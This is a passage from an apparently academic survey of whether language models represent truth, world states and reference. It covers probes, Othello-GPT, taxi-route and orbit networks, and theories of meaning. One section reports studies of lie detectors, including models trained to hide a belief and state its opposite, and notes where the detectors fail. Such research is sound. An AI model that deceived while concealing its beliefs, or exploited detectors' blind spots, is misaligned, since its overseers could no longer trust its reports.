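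Accuracy is the standard that compares a model's representations with the facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein liken it to the charity that Davidson's interpreter starts with. But researchers can test accuracy only on statements whose truth people have settled, and for nearly all of those, the labels "true" and "accepted by scientists" match. The use standard doesn't separate the two either, because a model that relied on what scientists accept would also do worse if someone tampered with that information. A better test would use statements that most of the training text gets wrong and that researchers have checked by other means. Probes for board positions in games avoid this problem, since a researcher can compare their output with the board.

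### Truth probes and lie detectors since 2025

More recent experiments suggest that the early probes failed partly because researchers read the wrong layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model. From layer 4 onward, the probes almost perfectly distinguished true from false in plain sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." But the probes from layers 4 to 10 misclassified nearly all negated sentences. They may have detected only that Paris is associated with France, which is a sign of truth in a plain sentence and of falsehood in a negated one. By the middle layers, a probe trained on plain sentences worked on negated ones too.

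This can't be the whole explanation of Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they read late layers, though of another model and with more complex probes. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes became reliable in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that they generalised less well when checking a statement took several steps. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct changed the direction the probe found. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard therefore holds at best for some layers and some kinds of statement.

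Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose probes with more than two classes. A probe with only two classes must label every statement true or false, including "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way." Contrast-consistent search makes this worse because it rewards confident answers.

Much of this research aims to detect lies, which requires knowing what a model believes as well as what is true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 models. One judged the reasoning a model writes before answering, one used the probabilities it assigns to words, and two were probes. All four worked better on more capable models when prompts induced the models to lie. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. The probes and the word-probability detector did much worse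 on these models. The judge of written reasoning still averaged 82 per cent across lies and honest answers, but partly because Cooney had confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

A simpler approach is to ask the model. On its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic reported that when models classified their own statements as truthful or not, they ranked a truthful statement above a lie 82 per cent of the time on average. The best method tested reached 88 per cent. Asking worked even for lies that the company had trained the models to tell. It had not trained them to defend those lies in other settings, so questioning them in a new setting could bring out a contradiction, as cross-examination does with a witness. This test would not detect a model that told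 the same lie in every setting.

### Three forecasters that make the same mistakes

People who doubt a model's answer sometimes ask another model. Agreement between the two is worth as much as independent testimony only if they would not have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Models shared more errors if they had the same developer or basic design, and also if they were more accurate. So replacing two models with more accurate ones may leave a user with less independent advice.

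*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made little difference. If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average forecast is as good as that of

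n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. With ρ at 0.77, three models are worth 1.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise this above 1.3.

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.2, three people are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human figures come from earlier research, not from people answering these 568 questions. An event nobody could have foreseen makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common.

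The three models are still better witnesses than the five who drew names from a hat. People who had observed things wrote much of the models' training text, so the models' answers can depend on the facts, if only at second hand. Without such a connection, consistent answers to a statement and its negation, or agreement between models, would be no evidence about the world. Even with one, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the same agreement would have been if the claim were false. For the same reason, Haugeland's walker could learn more from the animal's ear tag than from a second look in the dusk.

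## Networks trained on game moves, taxi routes and orbits: what they model

The rules of a board game determine where every piece is after each move, so a researcher can check a probe's output against the actual position. Several groups have used games, street maps and simulated planets in this way to look for world models. A world model is an internal structure that the system uses and that corresponds to a domain's states and the transitions between them.

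### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so the disc on a square may change colour many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, of the kind used in language models, on lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for every square except the central four, which are filled at the start. The network, Othello-GPT, was given no rules and no information that the symbols stood for squares or that C4 is next to B4. It was trained only to predict the next symbol.

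One version of the network learned from championship games, and another from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. The move the network rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time after training on random games, compared with 5.17 per cent after training on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained a copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on test games was still only 0.02 per cent.

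The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. More complex probes reduced this to 1.7 per cent in the best layer. A complex probe might work out the position from the moves by itself, so the researchers also tried such probes on a network with random weights. The error rate there was about 26 per cent, which suggests that the trained network, rather than the probe, did most of the computation needed to work out the position.

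To test whether the network used this information, they changed its activations until the probe's output showed one disc in a different colour. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Its predictions without the change averaged 2.68 errors against the same altered boards. The method worked equally well on positions that no legal game could reach, which could not have appeared in its training.

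Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they looked for the wrong thing. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so what matters is which discs belong to the player about to move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Whether a disc is black depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two in the right way. With the simpler reading, the researchers could flip a disc by adding a single vector **d**, scaled by a number α, to each layer's activations **x**:

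**x** → **x** + α**d**.

This worked as well as the earlier method, with 0.10 errors per position.

The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to find moves without first working out the board. Changing the board in its activations still changed its late moves, so it seems to use both methods.

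In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the board's layout. The models' board features were also very similar. But the models had all learned the same task, so they may also share shortcuts, as language models share errors in their forecasts.

### When does a structure represent something?

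Othello-GPT's board fits an old idea about how maps represent places. According to the theory of structural representation, a map represents a city because the relations between its marks match the relations between places, and because someone uses this match to get around. The match is a function f that pairs marks with places so that whenever marks a and b stand in a relation R, f(a) and f(b) stand in a corresponding relation S. For instance, if a is to the left of b on the map, f(a) is west of f(b). The tape in Sellars's robot pictured a building in much the same way.

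A match in structure is not enough to show that a network models something, because such matches are too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem for Bertrand Russell in 1928. If we pair each of 64 pebbles with a square of an Othello board, and call two pebbles "neighbours" when their squares are next to each other, the pebbles have the structure of the board. Any 64 objects could be given that structure in the same way. Even a written list of moves determines the position, so some function turns each list into the right board, but we wouldn't say that the list contains a picture of the board.

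Philosophers who defend the theory therefore emphasize how a system uses its representations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports two conditions from recent work. A feature of a network represents something only if it helps to cause the relevant behaviour and the way the network uses it explains the network's success. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes evidence of such a causal role. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. The Othello interventions show features that meet both conditions, unlike the pebbles, which meet neither.

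Use rules out the pebbles but leaves more than one candidate for what the network models. Suppose a village plays a game with the same rules as Othello, using red and green lanterns on 64 terraces. The written records of its games would look exactly like records of Othello, and Othello-GPT could produce legal moves for either game. The origin of the training records is no reason to choose discs for the more accurate version of the network, which learned from games that a program generated without any discs. This network seems best described as modeling positions in the abstract game, which people can play with discs or lanterns, just as they can play chess with a bottle cap for a rook. This answer would not work for a street map, because a map of one city can be wrong about that city even if it matches another.

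### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, and another from random walks.

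Both did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all of their next turns were legal, and probes could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of intersections 97 per cent of the time.

The researchers used a simplified version of Connect 4 to show why legal next moves prove little. Players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, though it keeps no record of the game. To find out whether a program distinguishes a column with 3 discs from one with 900, a tester has to test longer sequences of moves, because another 150 discs will fit in the first column but not in the second.

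Their own test has two parts. The compression part compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. How a driver got there makes no difference to where she can go next, so the network should allow the same onward routes after both. The researchers counted a direction as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1 per cent. They generated 30 onward routes following the first route and checked whether the network also allowed them following the second. A single disagreement counted as a failure.

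The distinction part of the test uses pairs of routes that end in different states, where some onward routes are possible from only one of the two states. Recall is the share of these differences that the network's predictions reflect, and precision is the share of the differences in its predictions that are real. The researchers also ran the whole test on the two versions of Othello-GPT, with openings in place of routes and board positions in place of intersections.

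| Network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Taxi, random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The last row is strong evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the board when trained on random games. The version trained on championship games did far worse, probably because strong players ignore most legal moves, so their games contain little information about which other moves were legal. The compression test may be too strict for this version. If two openings lead to the same position, and the network gives a weak but legal move a probability of 1.1 per cent after one and 0.9 per cent after the other, it fails the test even if it represents the position correctly.

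The researchers also drew the map that each taxi network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a generated route required one. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. The network's errors were therefore not just occasional mistakes in using an accurate map. The researchers' method produces a single map whether or not the network contains one, so the network may not have had one at all.

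To test how the networks handled detours, the researchers gave each turn a fixed chance of being replaced by another legal one. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 69 per cent with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, and to 8 per cent with a 10 per cent chance. The training routes averaged about 40 steps, so at the 1 per cent rate only about a third of routes would include a detour, and most of those must have failed. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns.

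The random walks probably helped that network because they included streets that no efficient driver would use. The other network was trained almost entirely on efficient routes, so a detour put it in a situation its training had not covered.

Vafa's group found similar gaps in the language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues determined where everyone sat. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it usually accepted at least one further clue after one set that it rejected after the other.

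### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes stones fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would make the same advance. They trained one on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its average squared error in predicting a planet's next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

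They then trained the network further on a few examples of the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so how a network extends the examples shows which rules it favours. If it had already been tracking masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough.

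The researchers gave the network trained on orbits the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test, they searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

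The five formulas are evidence that the network had no consistent law of gravity, not that it had learned five strange ones. The search always returns some formula, and when no simple formula fits well, small differences between samples can determine which one it returns.

The researchers also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on five solar systems. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small and the models have since been replaced by their developers, but it shows that a model may be able to state Newton's law and still fail to notice where it applies.

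In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the board they produced still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They may represent what helps with the next move more accurately than the board itself. The paper also cites a 2024 analysis that described Othello-GPT's calculations as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules instead of one coherent model.

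But learning the game did help with other questions about the board. A network first trained to predict moves then learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. The version of Othello-GPT that passed the test with longer continuations must retain more than the legal next moves, because two boards with the same legal next moves can allow different moves later.

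In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the orbit result partly to how the network received positions. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 intervals, and each interval had its own symbol. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of any other two. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. The network could hardly compute the force if it represented distances only roughly.

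Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions each could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the dimensions of the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to predict the next one because, for a short time step Δt,

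**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²,

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

This equation also implies that the acceleration is nearly a weighted sum of three positions, the two that the network received and the one it predicts. A linear probe that can find all three in the activations can therefore compute the force even if the network never did. Li's group changed the Othello discs represented in the activations to see whether the predictions changed, but Liu and colleagues didn't do this with the force or train their networks further on new tasks. Their results show that a network's design affects what probes can find in it, but not that the two-position network would have passed Vafa's test.

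An ellipse and a law of force both fit a planet's path, so a network could predict the path using either. Liu's networks predicted orbits better when they could use more past positions, which favours the ellipse. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, the old ellipse would no longer predict the planet's path, but someone who knew the law of force could work out the new path.

### Understanding by several mechanisms at once

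Beckmann and Queloz think evidence from inside networks can support claims that a model understands something, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding. On their account, a model has conceptual understanding if one internal feature responds to the same thing under many descriptions. In the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

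Understanding the state of the world involves connecting such features into facts and tracking changes. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seems to be a simple case. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that covers many facts, as Newton's law covers orbits and falling stones. Some networks appear to acquire one suddenly, when they switch, after a long period of memorising their training examples, to a method that also works on new ones. Researchers call this "grokking". Vafa's orbit network showed no sign of a compact mechanism for gravity.

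Beckmann and Queloz also argue that a model can use mechanisms of this sort alongside cruder shortcuts. That fits Othello-GPT's late moves well, so a single correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it. For example, the taxi network seemed to be using a map until the researchers forced a detour.

Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict the next piece of text only predicts text. The Othello interventions support their warning, since training on a list of symbols produced something that works like a board. The taxi experiment gives reason to doubt the opposite inference, that a network with good predictions must have learned whatever produced its data.

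### Is an illegal move impossible or only improbable?

Haugeland would have asked whether Othello-GPT treats an illegal move as unacceptable or merely as improbable, which none of the experimenters set out to test. On his view, a chess player who finds a rook where the rules say it can't be insists that something has gone wrong.

The network gives each square i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

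pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Since exp(z) is always above zero, every square gets some probability, including the illegal ones. Vafa's group therefore had to choose a cut-off themselves, which they set at 1 per cent.

In the random games, legal moves are all common and illegal moves never occur, so a network trained on these games gives legal moves a much higher probability. In championship games, legal but terrible moves are also very rare. Training lowers the probability of both terrible and illegal moves because they seldom or never appear in the records. Human players, however, have to take back an illegal move but not a terrible one.

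Tired people sometimes make illegal moves even though they know the rules, so the probability of an illegal move can't settle whether a network knows them. That depends on what happens after an illegal move. Othello-GPT can only output one of 60 squares, so its output can't indicate that a move was illegal. When Li's group changed its activations to represent positions that no legal game could reach, it predicted the moves that would be legal there. A person can do this too, as a puzzle, but she can also point out that the position is impossible.

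When the researchers in Li's study changed a disc's colour in one layer, the next layer could change it back, so they had to repeat the change in layer after layer. This looks like resistance, a little like the way the walker's later findings together counted against her glimpse of a deer, but it doesn't show that the network was enforcing a rule. The later layers still had access to the moves and could work out the colour again from them, and they would do this even if the altered position was legal.

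A better experiment would insert an illegal move into a game and compare its effect on the network with that of a legal move to which the network had assigned the same low probability. If the network's activations differed between the two moves, and the difference affected what it did next, it would have something like Haugeland's constitutive skill. Researchers could also add a symbol for "illegal" and train the network to produce it after such moves. If the network produced the symbol but then continued the game as before, it would have classified the move correctly without rejecting it.

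## A language model's sentence about Paris: reference learned from text

Othello-GPT's moves fit a game with discs and a game with lanterns equally well, so it hardly matters which game its states are about. It matters more which city a sentence is about. Suppose a language model is asked for a fact about Paris and answers, "The Eiffel Tower in Paris is 324 metres tall." This was true of the tower in France until March 2022, when a new radio aerial raised it to 330 metres. But Paris, Texas, also has an Eiffel Tower, which is about 20 metres tall. Something has to make the sentence about one Paris or the other before anyone can say how wrong it is.

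In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad pointed out that nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more words. A model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model cannot learn meaning. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands until it can imitate one of the islanders. When an islander describes a newly invented catapult, the octopus cannot understand the description, because it has only ever encountered words.

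Many people talk about Paris without having been there, and several philosophers have tried to explain the model's sentence about Paris in the same way as those people's sentences.

### Names passed from speaker to speaker

Kripke argued that someone can refer to a thing by name while knowing almost nothing about it. One person gives the thing its name, others learn it from her, and later uses refer to the thing because a chain of speakers leads back to it.

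Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models. In a version of their example, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though her only belief about Peano is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model may be in Lucy's position. The words in its training text already had histories of use, and if the model belongs to the community that uses "Paris" for the French city, its "Paris" refers to that city too.

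Kripke also required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it as her source did. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she is no longer referring to the emperor. It isn't clear that a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two ways around the problem. Steffen Koch argues that developers build models to continue past patterns of use, and that this provides the continuity Kripke's condition was meant to secure. Jessica Pepp drops the condition and holds that mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

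Koch's answer seems good enough for the name "Eiffel Tower". The aardvark's owner needs a new intention because she departs from the old use of the name. A model that continues a text about the tower as people usually do keeps to the existing use, so it doesn't need a new intention.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), arguing that philosophers had designed theories of reference around human beings and should remove the human peculiarities before applying them to machines. On their proposal, a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. For "Paris", that is presumably the French city. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the text about people of that name goes back to a famous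 boxer, then a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. A defender could look for the source of the information behind each use of a name, but would then have to explain how the model keeps the sources separate.

### A library that writes new sentences

We can explain why a library's books are about things without crediting the library with beliefs. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether the same is true of language models. On this view, which they call "bibliotechnism", models have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own, and they pass on meaning that people have created.

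If a page from a guidebook blows into a faulty photocopier, "Paris" on the copies still refers to Paris, even though nobody meant to copy it. But language models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a machine that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word is a copy, so it keeps its meaning. If the machine happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", however, they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, like a sentence formed in sand by the wind.

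They then consider a program that replaces the names in a sentence. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564." That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody ever wrote it, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that a language model similarly preserves what they call intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So the sentence about the Eiffel Tower can inherit both the reference of its words and whatever joins them into a meaningful sentence. It can still be false, since false sentences are intelligible too.

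Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language, English*, with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its speakers had written exactly the texts we have, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same output. They conclude that models respond to the statistics of text and not to its intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same copies for speakers of either language, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. Their example shows that nothing in the model alone determines whether its output is in English or English*. The history of the training text can still determine this, as the history of the original does for a photocopy.

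### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald found a case that is harder to explain on the library view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody had called him that, so no chain of earlier uses leads back to him. In a second case, a model makes a new picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts, which did not exist until the model produced them.

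If models have no intentions, the new names must get their reference from somebody else's. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- *The people who rated the model's answers during training.* Models that have had no such training can probably invent names just as well.
- *The model's makers.* The maker of a thermometer can give meaning to a reading that nobody has ever thought of. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
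- *The user who asks for the name.* The same request could reach the model by chance, from a program that strings random words together.
- *The reader.* Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but too generous. If a species of frog evolved to croak only before wet weather, with a croak that sounded like "rain", a listener could learn about the weather from it. The frog would still not have used the English word.

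The problem disappears if the model has beliefs and intentions, because it can then introduce a name as people do. According to interpretationism, the kind of view Dennett and Davidson held, a model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it is a good way to predict its behaviour. So Lederman and Mahowald count the new names as some evidence that models have such attitudes, though they also have some sympathy for the reply that the names refer to nothing.

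The name "Marion Starlight" is rather weak evidence. A reader recognises Robespierre from facts stated in words that already had a meaning, so the name may only abbreviate "the person who did these things", as "Mr X" might in a police file. If the model intended to refer to Robespierre, something in it must have singled him out before the description was complete. Researchers could test this by checking whether the activations carry information about Robespierre when the name first appears, and whether replacing that information with information about Danton changes the rest of the story. The picture is better evidence, but the model's text also describes the picture's parts as well as naming them.

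### Bats and the other Paris

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think even the old words mean nothing when a model produces them. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had suitable intentions, and that models have none.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example for the first premise is a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. Her intention therefore helps to fix what her word means, even when every listener understands it differently. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses",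 either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the problem general, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, and something about the speaker has to connect it with one of them.

They don't require Sita to be able to state her intention. She has separate concepts of the animal and the equipment, and it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to speak.

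They give several reasons for thinking that a model has nothing similar. Software cuts text into pieces that need not be meaningful and gives each piece a number. "Bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, in either sense. Training rewards the model only for predicting pieces of text, and when the model writes, it picks each piece partly at random. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the subway, but in their view the model has only stored which pieces of text tend to follow which.

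The argument about vectors holds only for the model's first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that earlier systems gave "bank" a single vector, whether the text was about rivers or money. Current models repeatedly adjust each word's vector, layer by layer, according to the words around it. The activations for "Paris" in a text about cowboy hats can therefore differ from those in a text about the Seine, and the difference can affect what the model writes next. This looks a good deal like Sita's case, in which she has two concepts and one of them leads her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still deny that the activations are *about* either city, but no longer on the grounds that the model can't tell the two apart.

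Grindrod rejects the first premise. He argues that philosophers have tested models against theories of how thoughts get their content, when they should have used theories of how words get theirs. A word gets its meaning from a language that already exists, so its user doesn't have to supply one. He draws on Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the thing named, from the consumers, who pick up the name from them. Parisians are producers for "Paris", and people who have only read about the city are consumers. On this account, a model can use names meaningfully but cannot act as a producer. That fits the cases well, since "Paris" caused no trouble and "Marion Starlight" did. Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Ruth Millikan's view that words, like organs, have functions because of what earlier instances did.

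Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why the output seems meaningful. They say readers pretend a competent speaker produced it, as someone might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence. They call the result "ersatz meaning", which recalls Haugeland's word for the intentionality people attribute to thermostats. The pretence is useful, they add, because people usually choose readings that teach them something.

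But the ant's trail would have been the same whatever English speakers had written, while the model's sentences depend on how people use the name "Paris". If English speakers had always used it for Rome, those sentences would mention the Colosseum. The theory of inherited reference appeals to this dependence, which seems enough for the model's sentence to be about the French city, at least in the way that a guidebook is.

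### The vector grounding problem

A guidebook has no inner states that could be about Paris as well. A model has activations, and Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière asked what could connect these with the world. They called this the vector grounding problem, and in their 2023 paper of that name they distinguished five things that people mean by "grounding":

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
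|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | A word with perception and action | Someone has climbed the tower |
| Communicative | Speakers with one another | A user explains that she means the Paris in Texas |
| Epistemic | A claim with a store of facts | A program looks the height up in a database |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Paris" goes with "capital" and "France" |
| Referential | An internal state with the thing it is about | The tower's height makes the state right or wrong |

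Mollo and Millière think the problem concerns referential grounding, because a system could have the other kinds of grounding without anything settling what its states are about. Relations between words are only what Sellars called moves within language, and a database only adds more symbols. A camera supplies more numbers, which need to be connected to the world as much as the numbers the model already had. So they think that a model needs neither a camera nor a body to represent Paris, and that having them would not guarantee that it did.

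Their own answer combines three conditions. A state that represents the tower's height must carry information about it, and the model must use that information. But, as with Joan's fox, a state that met only these two conditions could never be wrong, so it must also have the *function* of carrying the information. A history of selection gives it that function.

Once there is a standard of this kind, researchers can test whether a particular failure is a misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner describe such a test for grammar. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. If a probe finds that the activations represent the subject as plural, and changing only that information to "singular" corrects the verb, this is evidence that the model misrepresented the subject's number. The test assumes that the activations are supposed to track whether the subject is singular or plural,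 so it can't establish that standard.

### Selected to match the tower or the text?

At first, training selects only for predicting text. Patrick Butlin objected in 2021 that this is the wrong kind of history to give a state the function of tracking the world. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that a share q of texts about the tower give its height as 324 metres and the rest give 330, and that the model assigns probability p to "324" and 1 − p to "330". Its average loss is

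−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. If 90 per cent of the texts have the old figure, training pushes the model towards a probability of 0.9 for "324". A helicopter could lower another aerial onto the tower tomorrow, and this would change nothing until people wrote about it.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, answer objections of this kind by arguing that a model might represent the world in order to predict text. Scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see from the patterns those things produce, and a clever enough octopus could do the same about whatever lies at the other end of the cable. A model would predict texts about the tower better if it represented when the aerial went up and whether each text was written before then. This is a good answer to the claim that facts about the world are of no use in predicting text.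 But when people go on writing the old figure, training still favours that figure over the correct one, because it selects for tracking what people write, which usually but not always matches how things are.

Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training with human ratings. If the raters prefer accurate answers, the states that survive this training do so partly because they helped the model get the facts right. Those states would then have the function of tracking the world.

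That depends on how the raters work. One who checks the height on an old web page will reward "324", and the training will have selected for agreement with the web page. One who asks the people who run the tower will reward "330". When raters go by whatever sounds right to them, the model is again learning to match opinion, only this time the raters' opinion. (Training on results that a program can check leaves less room for opinion.)

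A further difficulty is that raters see only a tiny fraction of what a model can produce, and perhaps none ever judged an answer about the Eiffel Tower. Millikan offers an answer. A chameleon may turn a shade that none of its ancestors ever turned, but its colour is still supposed to match what it is sitting on, because selection favoured the mechanism that does the matching. Similarly, a state that no rater ever affected could have the function of tracking the tower's height if training had favoured a general mechanism for getting facts right. It is uncertain whether models have such a mechanism. One reason for doubt is that the probes for truth worked across some kinds of statement but failed across others.

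Lederman and Mahowald object that this account makes too much depend on human ratings, since models trained without them also produce text that seems meaningful. Both sides could be right, because such a model's text may inherit its reference to Paris from the human writing it was trained on, even if none of the model's internal states has the function of tracking the city.

### From representing to believing

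Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions from different theories of representation. The internal states must carry information, help cause the output, support roughly sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They conclude that models represent the world to a higher degree than a robot vacuum cleaner, which also partly meets some of the conditions.

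In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on Llama 2, a model that had learned only from text, and recovered the positions of cities and landmarks well enough to draw a recognisable map of the world. In an earlier experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples that matched names for reds with numerical colour codes, and it could then find codes for blues. To check that it wasn't recalling the codes from its training text, they rotated the whole colour space so that the familiar codes no longer applied. These results show that a model can learn much of the layout of places and colours from the way people write about them.

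Goldstein and Levinstein point out that nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires dispositions to act. A woman who believes that the tower is 324 metres tall will say so, but she will also expect a 327-metre mast to be taller, and will fly her drone above 324 metres to clear it. For a model, they think the crucial issue is whether its output is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. If rewording a question changes the answer, attributing a belief explains little. They find that models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that belief and desire make possible, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

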